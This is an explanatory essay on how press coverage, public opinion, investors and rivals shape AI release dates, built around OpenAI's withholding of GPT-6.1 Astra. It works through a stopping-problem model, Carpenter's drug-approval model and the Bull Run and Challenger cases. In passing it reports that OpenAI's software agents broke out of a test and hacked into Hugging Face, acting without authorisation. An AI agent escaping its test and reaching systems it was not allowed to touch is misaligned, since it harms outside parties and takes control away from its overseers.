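# Public and Media Pressure on AI Deployment Timelines

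## What public pressure on a release date is, and when it distorts

Public pressure on AI deployment timelines is the influence that press coverage, campaigns, users and public opinion have on when companies and governments put AI systems into use. Such pressure is older than AI. Newspapers and campaigners have pressed generals to march, regulators to approve drugs and companies to ship products, and at other times have pressed them to wait. Researchers and commentators disagree about how often such pressure changes decisions and whether it improves them.

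Several of these pressures were present around the time OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In a poll of Americans that ended eight days earlier, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Competition pushed toward release, as OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, launched a new model on the day of the announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. A day later, President Donald Trump told an audience in Washington that he would "never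 stifle" AI's growth, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### Terms

Public pressure means praise, criticism, ridicule, alarm or organised demands from the press, users, campaigners or the wider public that reach whoever makes a decision. It may carry no clear instruction. A mid-September 2026 survey of 2,051 American adults, reported by CBS News in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that they wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. An executive could cite that survey to support either an earlier or a later release.

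The pressure acts on a release decision, the choice to launch, delay, restrict, withdraw or retire a system. Many such decisions fall between full release and no release. In a staged release, a developer gives a few users access first and more users access later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI planned the launch of the earlier GPT-6 Astra this way at the start of September 2026, with selected organisations first and paying customers some days later, while only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities. A release threshold is a test result or safeguard that a developer has said in advance it will require before release.

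Perceived delay is lateness as outsiders judge it against an announced date, a rival or an expectation. A system can seem late even when work on it is going as fast as it should. The counterfactual date is when the organisation would have made the release decision without the pressure. If the actual date is the same, even intense pressure had no effect on timing.

### Other pressures on a date

A company that loses customers to a faster rival has a reason to hurry even if the press never mentions that it is behind. In practice, competition and public pressure often occur together. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, as Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Their public criticism had force because they had a comparable product to switch to, and a monopolist could have ignored the same complaint much more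 easily.

Investors also make demands on companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stay private for now because a stock market listing could push it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, as Raj (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*. Altman has also said he would be happy to stand before investors, say "I'm sorry" and act against their financial interest, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. His statement about what he would do is weaker evidence than a record of having done it. Public alarm can also reach a company through its investors. Jackson saw signs in late September that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and thought OpenAI would have noticed before it made its announcement.

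A government order differs from public pressure because it takes away the company's choice. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reported. If the court agrees, OpenAI will need those checks before it can deploy a new model. Until then, the motion is one more source of pressure for the company to consider, and it comes from an official who answers to voters.

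Schedule pressure is the push inside an organisation to keep to a date. It may start with a budget, a conference booking or a manager's promise. Public pressure also usually reaches testers in this form. An engineer may never read the hostile article that worried the chief executive, and may hear only that the launch is now on the first of the month.

### How pressure reaches a decision

Public pressure most plainly takes the form of direct criticism of the person or body in charge. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has described this pressure at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. As the agency nears its deadline for reviewing a drug, investors, financial analysts and patient groups all begin to comment. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter said that the main consequence of missing the deadline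 is damage to the agency's reputation, and that money matters less.

Public pressure often takes the form of criticism that decision-makers anticipate before anyone has complained. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a former FDA employee named Miller recalls a supervisor who agreed that the data on a new drug were compelling but refused to sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor argued, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Anticipated criticism is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the press. Altman hinted at it the day after the GPT-6.1 announcement, when he told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its work so that it could make confident claims about safety and "people don't have a bunch of anxiety", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

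Politicians pass on public pressure and sometimes add to it. Miller's example is the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which the FDA approved and which temporarily paralysed a small number of patients. After such an error, he writes, "the media pounces, the public denounces, and Congress pronounces". *AI bosses to attend meeting with Trump as safety pressure builds* (The Straits Times) describes American voters in the autumn of 2026 pushing lawmakers to slow AI down while Trump urged speed to outpace China. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an early October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow. Companies in that position face public opinion both directly and through officials who respond to it with hearings or decide to resist it.

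Users can back up a complaint by canceling their subscriptions, which reduces the company's income. Threatening to cancel is easy, though, and the company can usually tell from its sales figures within weeks whether customers meant it.

Public pressure can also reach a company through its staff, though less obviously. In July 2026 OpenAI's software agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that researchers at the AI companies were seriously worried afterwards. Worry based on what researchers saw in their own tests is technical judgement rather than public pressure. It becomes public pressure when press coverage, or reproaches from friends and former colleagues, change what they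 are willing to work on. Former staff can also prompt such coverage. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned publicly in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleagues then read about his warning in the press.

The last channel of pressure is an organisation's own announcement of a date. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues define a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it. A company that announces a launch date sets the target, but its audience decides whether to penalise a delay. In 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, about a week before the planned launch. In *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, the technology site PhoneArena said the wait was worthwhile and pointed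 to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had recently begun posting antisemitic messages after an update.

### Release as a stopping problem

All these channels work by changing what a decision-maker expects to lose. The waiting loss is what that person expects to lose, including through criticism, from each further week of testing or preparation. The error loss is what they expect to lose, including through blame, if the released system fails. Mathematicians call the choice between releasing and waiting a stopping problem, in which one can at each moment either act or accept a further loss to learn more. A developer who weighs the two losses sensibly keeps testing for as long as another week prevents more expected harm than it causes.

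Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that would cause a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from releasing it immediately is 10 units. Suppose also that each week of testing halves the remaining chance of the flaw. The first week reduces the expected loss by 5 units, and the next three reduce it by 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. If each week of delay causes a loss of 1 unit, the developer stops testing after three weeks, because a fourth would lose 1 unit and save only 0.625. The system then has a 1.25% chance of containing the flaw.

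If newspapers ridicule the delay until the loss from waiting reaches 3 units a week, only the first week of testing is still worthwhile, so the developer releases after one week with a 5% risk. If the press instead spreads alarm about failures, and the loss from an error doubles to 200 units, each week of testing is worth twice as much as before. The fourth week now saves 1.25 units, more than the 1 unit lost by waiting, so the developer tests for four weeks and releases with a 0.625% risk.

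| Situation | Waiting cost per week | Error cost | Weeks of testing | Risk left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 1 | 100 | 3 | 1.25% |
| Ridicule of the delay | 3 | 100 | 1 | 5% |
| Alarm about failure | 1 | 200 | 4 | 0.625% |

A developer can feel public pressure and still keep the same release date. Weak pressure may have no effect, since any waiting cost between 0.625 and 1.25 in this example gives the same three weeks of testing. Opposite pressures can also cancel. If ridicule doubles the waiting cost while alarm doubles the error cost, the developer still tests for three weeks.

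Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, worked out a fuller version for drug approval, and studies of FDA deadlines have since put the idea of waiting cost to statistical use. In Carpenter's model a regulator watches harm build up in clinical trials as X(t) = µt + σz(t). Here µ is the drug's true danger, t is the length of the review so far, and σz(t) is random noise. The regulator cannot observe µ and has to estimate it. If the regulator's uncertainty at the start is s, the uncertainty left after a review of length t is

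S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²).

This shrinks quickly at first and slowly later, so each month of review teaches less than the one before. Against the value of learning stands A, the payoff from approving. A depends on how many people have the disease, on how many drugs already treat it, and on what Carpenter calls a political multiplier: the number of citizens who will press the agency or its political masters for every patient. The best policy is to approve once the estimated danger falls to a barrier

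η(t) = δA − V(t),

where δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future and V(t) is the value of waiting for more data, which contains S(t)² as a factor. A sensible regulator thus holds a drug back for a while even after its estimated danger has dropped below δA, because the next batch of data might still change the verdict. Louder demand raises A, which raises the barrier, and Carpenter proved that the expected time to approval then gets shorter.

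Carpenter's model of drug approval fits software imperfectly. Carpenter treats approval as irreversible because a recall cannot restore the regulator's reputation. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off, and a staged release further reduces the harm from a flaw by limiting how many people encounter it early. An open-weight model is closer to Carpenter's case because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing in the worked example also removes flaws week by week, whereas Carpenter's regulator only learns how dangerous a drug already is, and some drugs never win approval.

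### Distortion and correction

Pressure distorts a decision when it changes the decision in a way that does not reflect real costs or benefits to the people affected. The worked example shows why nobody can recognise a distortion from the release date alone.

If the original figures were right for everyone affected by the ridiculed developer's release, each week of waiting harmed them by 1 unit and the flaw would harm them by 100. Three weeks of testing would have meant 3 units of harm from waiting and 1.25 of expected harm from the flaw, or 4.25 in total. Releasing after one week meant 1 unit from waiting and an expected 5 from the flaw, or 6 in total. The extra 2 units a week were only the developer's embarrassment, and the pressure distorted the decision because avoiding that embarrassment left everyone else 1.75 units worse off.

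Suppose instead that users really were losing 3 units a week, perhaps because the system detects a disease that doctors miss, and that the developer had not noticed. Three weeks of testing would then mean a total loss of 10.25 units, 9 from waiting and 1.25 in expected harm from flaws. One week would mean a loss of 8, with 3 from waiting and 5 from flaws. The same articles still lead to release after one week, but now they correct the developer's mistake and leave the public 2.25 units better off. Alarm can also either correct or distort the date. The fourth week of testing is a small gain if a flaw would do 200 units of harm, and a small loss if it would do 100.

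Whether pressure distorted a release date therefore depends on what the people affected gained or lost by the change, not on the decision-maker's motives. A chief executive who delays purely from fear of headlines may still arrive at the right date if the headlines are about a harm the company had left out of its calculations. The people affected have to include outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer in the test that ended with the break-in.

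Lost customers are harder to classify than embarrassment. A user who leaves because the delayed product would have been valuable to them has suffered a real loss, unless they get an equally good product from a rival that afternoon, in which case the loss is only the company's.

There are reasons to expect pressure to favour either haste or delay, though writers on drug regulation disagree about which. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that favours free markets, holds that it favours delay. Its *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* quotes the remark that officials get "no credit" for lives saved by acting quickly, while a harmful drug angers Congress and the media. Carpenter and colleagues argue that deadlines create pressure towards haste, because a missed deadline is visible at once, while the harm from a poorer decision appears late and uncertainly, if at all.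 Both can be right. Without a fixed date, the victims of a bad product are easier to identify than the people harmed by waiting. Once there is a date, everyone can see when an organisation is late. By that reasoning, an AI company that announces launch dates should feel more pressure towards haste than one that says nothing until it is ready.

In the worked example, releasing far too early is worse than releasing equally far too late, but releasing slightly too early is not. With the original figures, releasing one week too early adds 0.25 units to the total cost, and releasing one week too late adds 0.375. Releasing three weeks too early, with no testing, adds 5.75 units, while releasing three weeks too late adds only about 1.9. This is because each week cut from testing doubles the remaining harm, while each extra week adds at most 1 unit. The result depends on the numbers chosen, and could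 easily be reversed for a system that would save many lives from its first day.

### Attributing a decision to pressure

Before anyone can apply this test, it has to be clear that pressure moved the date at all. That is usually the hardest part.

Companies make release decisions in private, and even their competitors know little about them. When asked in November 2026 whether Anthropic's approach to safety was sound, Sam Altman said he did not know. He added that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either, and that the result was a race "in the fog of war" (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

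Several causes also tend to occur together. In the days around the GPT-6.1 announcement, OpenAI faced poor test results, new disclosures about its agents, the Florida motion, a coming Senate hearing, a rival's launch and a White House lunch. Any of these could make a company cautious, and a few could make it hurry.

The company's own explanations do not settle the question. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for safety. Altman was more relaxed. According to *Άλτμαν*, on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, he told CNBC that the model was slightly worse on some safety evaluations and that the company was holding it back more out of extra caution than because of any great danger. In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, the software developer Reece (2026) guessed that OpenAI had arranged the newspaper interview to lower hopes before its developer conference the next day. Jackson expected others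 to call the whole thing a publicity stunt, and thought that many people in the industry were sincerely afraid. These readings are compatible. A company would say that it had followed its test results whether it had done so or had acted out of fear of the headlines, so the statement is weak evidence for either explanation.

The fact that a group benefited from a decision does not show that it influenced the decision. Large drug companies get faster approvals, and many scholars took this as a sign that industry had captured the regulator. Carpenter's model produces the same pattern with a neutral regulator, because the agency knows frequent applicants better and is less uncertain about their products. Similarly, a release that pleases the press may have happened for reasons other than press pressure.

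Documents from the time, such as emails, minutes and dated test reports, are better evidence than interviews given afterwards, especially if the writers did not expect outsiders to read them. A release threshold set in advance is particularly useful. If a company holds back a model that misses the threshold, pressure is not needed to explain the decision. If the company releases the model anyway, something other than the threshold must explain the decision, and pressure is one possibility. But pressure may also have shaped the threshold itself.

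The order of events can rule out some causes. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI disclosed its agents' unauthorised activity, then paused training of its most advanced models, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra a day before the White House lunch. Nothing said at the lunch can have caused the decision to hold back the model, but anticipation of the lunch could have. Chronology is therefore more useful for ruling out unexpected events than scheduled ones.

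Comparing releases can help show whether public pressure affected a decision. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and a set of always-on agents, according to the Gulf News article *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves another model*. The public mood was the same for all of them, so mood alone cannot explain why OpenAI held one back. The comparison is imperfect because a company might also give up one prominent model to avoid opposition to the others. A claim that pressure mattered should also include an estimate of when the launch would have happened without it, since a shift of a year is more concerning than a shift of two days.

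### Four views

Four views of public pressure recur in arguments about technology and military programmes. The first is that criticism of delay hurries programmes into failure, because it makes waiting harder without speeding up the work. The second is that public pressure corrects harmful delay by forcing organisations to count losses that fall on other people. The third is that public alarm holds back useful technology, because the victims of a failure are easier to see than the people an earlier release would have helped. The fourth is that rivals, money and technical readiness set the dates, and publicity mostly changes how organisations explain them.

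## The view that criticism of delay hurries programmes into failure

People outside a programme can easily see that it is late, but they can rarely see how risky it is. A postponed launch is news the same day, and critics need no technical knowledge to mock it. A weak seal or a half-trained regiment can look sound until it fails. On this view, criticism of delay is dangerous because it adds to the pressure to go ahead without making the risk of failure any easier to see.

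The argument is stronger for an organisation that releases many times. In the worked example above, the ridiculed developer released with a 5% risk of failure. At that risk, an organisation could hurry ten releases in a row and still have about a 60% chance of seeing no failure. Each success would make the critics look right and the testers look too cautious, which would make the next delay harder to defend.

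Each postponement also makes the next more embarrassing. A first delay may draw no comment, but a fourth in a month looks like incompetence, even if it is the only one made for a serious reason.

A historical case supports this view only if the people in charge felt the criticism, went ahead earlier because of it, and failed because they went early. Two well-known candidates are the Battle of Bull Run and the space shuttle Challenger. (The Vanguard rocket, which exploded on live television in 1957, is a case of rivalry more than of criticism.)

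### Bull Run, 1861

The American Civil War began in April 1861. By June the North had gathered an army around Washington, and the Confederate government had moved its capital to Richmond, Virginia, about 100 miles to the south. The Confederate Congress planned to meet there on 20 July. On 26 June the New York Tribune, one of the most widely read newspapers in the North, printed a notice headed "The Nation's War-Cry". In the notice, which began "Forward to Richmond!", the newspaper demanded that the army hold the city by 20 July. It reprinted the notice day after day into early July.

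Fitz-Henry Warren, the Tribune's Washington correspondent, wrote the slogan, and Charles Dana, the managing editor, kept it in print. Horace Greeley, the paper's editor, did not write it. Other newspapers and many Republican politicians also wanted an advance. The Tribune added a deadline based on the Confederate Congress's calendar, not the state of the Union army.

Brigadier General Irvin McDowell, who was to lead the advance, had never commanded troops in battle. Most of his roughly 35,000 men had been soldiers for less than three months, and he asked for time to train them. Historians usually attribute the reply, "You are green, it is true, but they are green also", to President Lincoln. McDowell later told a congressional committee that he had wanted "a little time" and had got none. At a White House meeting on 29 June, Winfield Scott, the army's elderly commanding general, also argued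 against an early attack. He wanted to blockade the South and train an army for an autumn campaign. Lincoln decided to go ahead with the attack.

McDowell planned to march on 8 July, but a shortage of wagons and the late arrival of regiments held him back until 16 July. His men marched slowly, partly because they kept breaking ranks to pick blackberries and look for water. Confederate troops from the Shenandoah Valley used the time to reach the battlefield by train. On 21 July McDowell attacked across Bull Run, a stream near the railway junction at Manassas, and drove the Confederates back through the morning. Fresh Confederate troops counterattacked in the afternoon, and the Union retreat became a rout. About 460 Union soldiers died, and some 2,400 more were wounded or missing.

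Two days after the battle the Tribune blamed the cabinet and called for its removal. On 25 July Greeley published a signed statement headed "Just Once". He accepted responsibility for urging an advance, said the phrase "Forward to Richmond!" was not his, and barred the paper from further criticism of army movements. On 29 July he wrote privately to Lincoln that this was his seventh sleepless night, and suggested that the president might have to make peace on the Confederates' terms. Greeley's remorse is poor evidence that the paper's campaign caused the battle, since he knew little more than his readers about how Lincoln had reached the decision to advance. Rival editors who blamed the Tribune had commercial reasons to do so.

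The army also had a deadline that did not depend on what newspapers wrote about Richmond. In April Lincoln had called up 75,000 militiamen for ninety days, and their terms began to run out in the second half of July. On the day of the battle, a Pennsylvania regiment and a New York artillery battery whose terms had ended marched away from the front as the guns opened fire. If McDowell had waited until August to train his army further, he would have had to send such units home and rely on newer volunteers who had signed up for three years.

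Lincoln also had his own reasons to attack. The Confederates at Manassas were about 25 miles from Washington and had fewer men there than McDowell, and an early victory might have discouraged the rebellion before it could organise. Montgomery Meigs, the army's quartermaster general, argued at the White House meeting that it was better to beat the Confederates near Washington than to go deep into unhealthy country to fight them. Delay would also have given the Confederates time to train, and in the terms of the stopping problem, another month of preparation is worth less when the enemy is preparing too.

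The Tribune's campaign did not start the planning for the attack, since McDowell gave Scott his plan around 24 June, two days before the slogan first appeared. The campaign could still have affected the decision on 29 June. Northern impatience also predated the slogan, as Scott had warned in May that loyal Unionists would demand action before the army was ready.

Scott's behaviour after the defeat is better evidence of pressure than Greeley's. In front of several congressmen, Scott called himself a coward to Lincoln for not resisting the battle when the army was in no condition to fight. Lincoln asked whether Scott meant that the president had forced him into it, and Scott avoided the question. William Richardson, one of the congressmen, repeated the exchange in the House of Representatives. Scott evidently felt pressured, but he did not say whether the pressure came from Lincoln, the newspapers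 or the general mood in Washington.

James McPherson, in *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988), judged McDowell's plan good for veteran troops, which McDowell did not have. Historians generally treat the Tribune as the loudest voice in a wider demand for action, and give the expiring enlistments and Lincoln's judgement at least as much weight. If the Tribune alone had kept quiet, the army would probably have marched at about the same time. Lincoln might have accepted Scott's autumn campaign if the whole Northern public had been patient, and that could have delayed the march by months.

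It is also uncertain whether the Union lost because of haste. McDowell came close to winning, and Robert Patterson, the Union general ordered to keep the Confederates in the Shenandoah Valley occupied, failed to hold them there. The government overruled a commander's sound warning while the public was demanding action, but this does not show that public pressure was the reason.

### Ridicule before the Challenger launch

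The evidence on Challenger is much fuller. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986) draws on sworn testimony that the people involved gave within weeks of the accident. NASA launched the shuttle on the morning of 28 January 1986. Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. All seven people aboard died, including Christa McAuliffe, who was to have been the first schoolteacher in space.

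NASA's previous shuttle mission, 61-C, launched on 12 January on the seventh scheduled attempt. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, singled out the attempt of 10 January in *Challenger* (2008). Forecasters had predicted marginal weather at best, but managers went ahead with the countdown and had to call it off in a downpour 45 minutes before the scheduled liftoff. Aldrich sensed that his colleagues felt "almost foolish" afterwards. Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight, told the Rogers Commission that the press had "roundly criticized" the agency for the delays.

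The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Selfishness Played a Role in the Shuttle Disaster* quotes Richard Smith, the director of Kennedy Space Center, as saying that at every delay the press would say "here's a bunch of idiots who can't even handle a launch schedule". Smith added that anyone who thought this had no impact was stupid. He made the remark after the accident, though the piece does not identify his audience, and he was describing press criticism of delays in general, not the decision to launch Challenger. The writer could not recall seeing any such stories but accepted that there had been a few.

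Some coverage was mocking. On 27 January, after another failed launch attempt, the CBS Evening News called the day's events "high-tech low comedy". Other reports were sober. When NASA postponed an earlier Challenger flight in February 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Challenger Delayed Again* gave the new date and noted that the setback threatened the year's schedule.

McAuliffe's presence raised the number of journalists at the launch to about 800, roughly five times as many as at the previous one, according to Time's *Covering the Awful Unexpected*. But most television editors had come to see shuttle flights as routine, and CNN was the only network to carry the launch live, Time reported. NASA's managers may have felt more closely watched than they were. That would not weaken the first view, since decision-makers respond to the criticism they expect as well as the criticism they get.

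### The postponements of 25 to 27 January

The best evidence that embarrassment affected a launch decision comes from a postponement. On the evening of Saturday 25 January, the managers met to decide whether to try to launch the next morning, when clouds and heavy rain were forecast. According to Aldrich, NASA usually started the countdown if there was any chance of acceptable weather. This time, remembering the failed attempt of 10 January, the managers strongly agreed to wait. Moore told the Rogers Commission that they did so even though several congressmen and a Chinese delegation had come to watch and they had heard that the vice president might stop by.

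The front slowed overnight, and on Sunday the weather at launch time looked good. Forecasters had expected temperatures in the mid-sixties Fahrenheit (about 18°C) that weekend, far warmer than on the day Challenger flew. If Aldrich is right about why the managers waited, fear of looking foolish made them more cautious and, by bad luck, pushed the launch towards colder weather. Their embarrassment came partly from their own poor judgement, so the press was not solely responsible. The episode nevertheless shows that ridicule can slow an organisation as well as hurry it, depending on whether people mock its delays or its botched countdowns.

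Publicity could also make a delay attractive. In the Los Angeles Times piece *The Day Reality Rained Down*, a reporter recalls discussing with a NASA official the advantages of missing Super Bowl Sunday, when the launch would have competed with the game for the top of the evening news. However, the reporter misremembers the order of events, placing the hatch bolt trouble and high winds before the game, when both occurred the day after.

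The problem on Monday 27 January was easy to mock. Technicians could not remove a bolt from the handle on the shuttle's hatch. They sent for a battery-powered drill, which took a long time to arrive and then did not have enough charge. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that spectators in the stands could hear the mechanics grumbling over the loudspeakers. By the time the technicians cut the bolt off with a hacksaw, about two and a half hours had passed and the crosswinds had risen above the safety limit, so NASA had to postpone the launch again.

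### How the engineers lost the argument

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. On earlier flights, hot gas had sometimes eroded these rings or leaked past the first one. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch pad might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The engineers feared that the joints would not seal, because cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap.

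*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in *Power to Explore*, describes what followed. The book is a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the NASA centre that managed the boosters. At 8:45 that evening the engineers explained their fears to Marshall's managers by telephone. They recommended that NASA launch only at 53°F (12°C) or above, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast for launch time was 29°F (−2°C).

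Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, pointing out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F and that four motors Thiokol had tested on the ground at 47 to 52°F had not leaked. When they asked Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring expert, to quantify the danger, he said he could not. George Hardy, the senior Marshall engineer on the call, said that Thiokol's reasoning "appalled" him but that he would not launch against its advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

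Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Two engineers repeated their warnings until they realised that the senior managers were not listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". At 11 p.m. the company told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that the launch should go ahead. Nobody spoke when Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle projects manager, asked whether anyone disagreed.

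Nobody graphed temperature against O-ring damage, though a simple graph might have changed the outcome. Only three of the 20 earlier flights at 66°F or above had trouble with the O-rings in these joints, while all four flights below 63°F did. The engineers had the figures to make a strong case, but the telephone discussion narrowed to a comparison of two flights.

Lund later said that Thiokol had found itself in the wrong position: "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Normally the company had to prove that its rocket was safe. The first view predicts this reversal, because once delay has become damaging, the person asking for it has to justify it. But Mulloy explained his outburst differently, saying that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent a new temperature rule. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, recalled in a Daily Herald retrospective that the company's managers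 changed their minds under pressure from NASA officials and their own superiors. In these accounts the pressure comes from a customer and from bosses, not from reporters.

### Schedule pressure and outside pressure

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch "flawed", mainly because the officials with the final say did not know of the engineers' objection or of the recent history of O-ring damage. When the Commission's chairman first made this criticism in February, William Lucas, Marshall's director, said the decision had been sound, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported.

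The Rogers Commission also found heavy schedule pressure inside NASA. The nine shuttle missions flown in 1985 had already strained the agency, yet it planned 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. Budget cuts had left NASA so short of spares that technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to prepare Challenger. Some workers worked 72 or more hours a week, and fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before a planned launch of mission 61-C. Henry Hartsfield, an astronaut, told investigators that crews later in 1986 would have had so little training time that somebody would have needed to demand a delay.

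The pace also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held its main readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while 61-C was still in orbit. Four days later inspectors found O-ring erosion in 61-C's boosters, too late for the review. So hurry can do harm even when no one decides to take a bigger risk. In the stopping problem, a test is useful only if its result arrives before the release decision.

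Public image contributed to this schedule, but mostly indirectly. NASA had long advertised the shuttle as making space travel "routine and economical", and a high flight rate supported that claim. NASA also had paying customers with launch dates. Politicians added to the workload when a senator and a congressman joined missions at a late stage. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, told investigators that complaints about late changes counted for little against the political advantages of making them. *Countdown to Disaster* (1986), a reconstruction published by the Los Angeles Times soon after the accident, listed the press among the pressures on engineers, along with frustrated customers and the launch schedule. NASA denied that it had cut corners. Investigators again found schedule pressure at NASA after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

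The Rogers Commission firmly concluded that NASA's officials alone had decided to launch Challenger. Everyone with a key role in the decision swore that no outsider had intervened or applied pressure. It was rumoured at the time that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for President Reagan's State of the Union address, due on the evening of the launch, but the Commission found no plan for a live link with the crew during the speech. In *7 myths about the Challenger shuttle disaster*, Oberg (2006) includes the story that politicians had demanded the launch.

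However, in a memorandum of 8 January, NASA had proposed that Reagan use the speech to tell Congress about McAuliffe, who would be orbiting the Earth as he spoke. The opinion piece that quotes Smith argues that the agency thereby put pressure on itself, because those words would be true only if she launched by 28 January. That motive is plausible, but the piece offers no evidence that anyone mentioned the speech while deciding whether to launch.

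The Commission's finding is therefore stronger evidence that the White House did not telephone than that ridicule had no influence. A witness can truthfully swear that nobody applied pressure and still dread more jokes on the evening news. Moore did much the same when he denied any political pressure and, in the same answer, described the criticism in the press.

### Whether the ridicule was decisive

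Aldrich has tried to separate the effect of ridicule on mood from its effect on decisions. He wrote that the media "could never goad NASA into making any decision regarding a launch", but also that constant negative scrutiny, amounting to ridicule during the 61-C delays, had a "tangible effect" on the atmosphere in which the managers met. The two statements are compatible if atmosphere affects how hard people look for problems or how willing they are to raise them. They are harder to reconcile if, as Aldrich also believed, memories of a failed countdown helped persuade his colleagues to postpone on 25 January.

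A stronger reason to doubt that ridicule caused the launch is that the managers on record as having noticed it, Moore, Aldrich and Smith, all testified to the Rogers Commission that they had not heard of Thiokol's objection before the launch. Mulloy had telephoned Aldrich at about 11 p.m. on 27 January, but Aldrich said they talked about the ships that would recover the boosters and did not discuss the O-rings. Ridicule may have made these officials keener to launch, but it cannot have led them to dismiss Thiokol's warning, because they had not received it.

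Mulloy, Hardy and Reinartz did hear the warning. They may have felt the agency's embarrassment, which may have made them less willing to report another possible delay. But two other explanations do not involve the press. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he regarded the matter as settled and that it was his own decision not to take the engineers' concerns higher. His deputy, Judson Lovingood, had thought Aldrich should know about them. Marshall's representative at Kennedy Space Center suspected rivalry with the Johnson Space Center, where Aldrich worked.

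Power to Explore goes further and argues that the Commission oversimplified the story, dismissing the testimony of Marshall's staff and distorting what earlier documents said about the hazard. The Commission had concluded that Marshall's managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to tell their superiors. In the book's account, the managers had studied the joints, believed they were safe, and reported their conclusions. If so, they did not knowingly accept a danger to escape criticism.

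The history relies heavily on the recollections of people with reputations to defend, and by its own account their confidence rested on weak analysis. Two Marshall engineers had called the joint's design "completely unacceptable" in 1979, and another, Ben Powers, told his boss the night before the launch that it was too cold to fly. But the order of events supports the argument that the managers were confident before the ridicule began. After an O-ring failure came to light in 1985, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. He was in that habit well before the mockery of December and January. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that O-ring damage came to seem normal because it had not yet caused a disaster. This resembles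 the run of lucky releases in the worked example, but Vaughan's explanation does not depend on hostile newspapers.

Money may explain Thiokol's reversal better than publicity does. According to Power to Explore, the company could earn up to 14% of its contract's value for saving costs and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record, although it faced a large penalty if a mission failed. In December 1985 NASA had also announced rules for bringing in a second supplier of booster motors, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly. Thiokol's managers were negotiating with NASA in January 1986 and had strong reason to please it. According to the same history, the Commission overlooked this threat.

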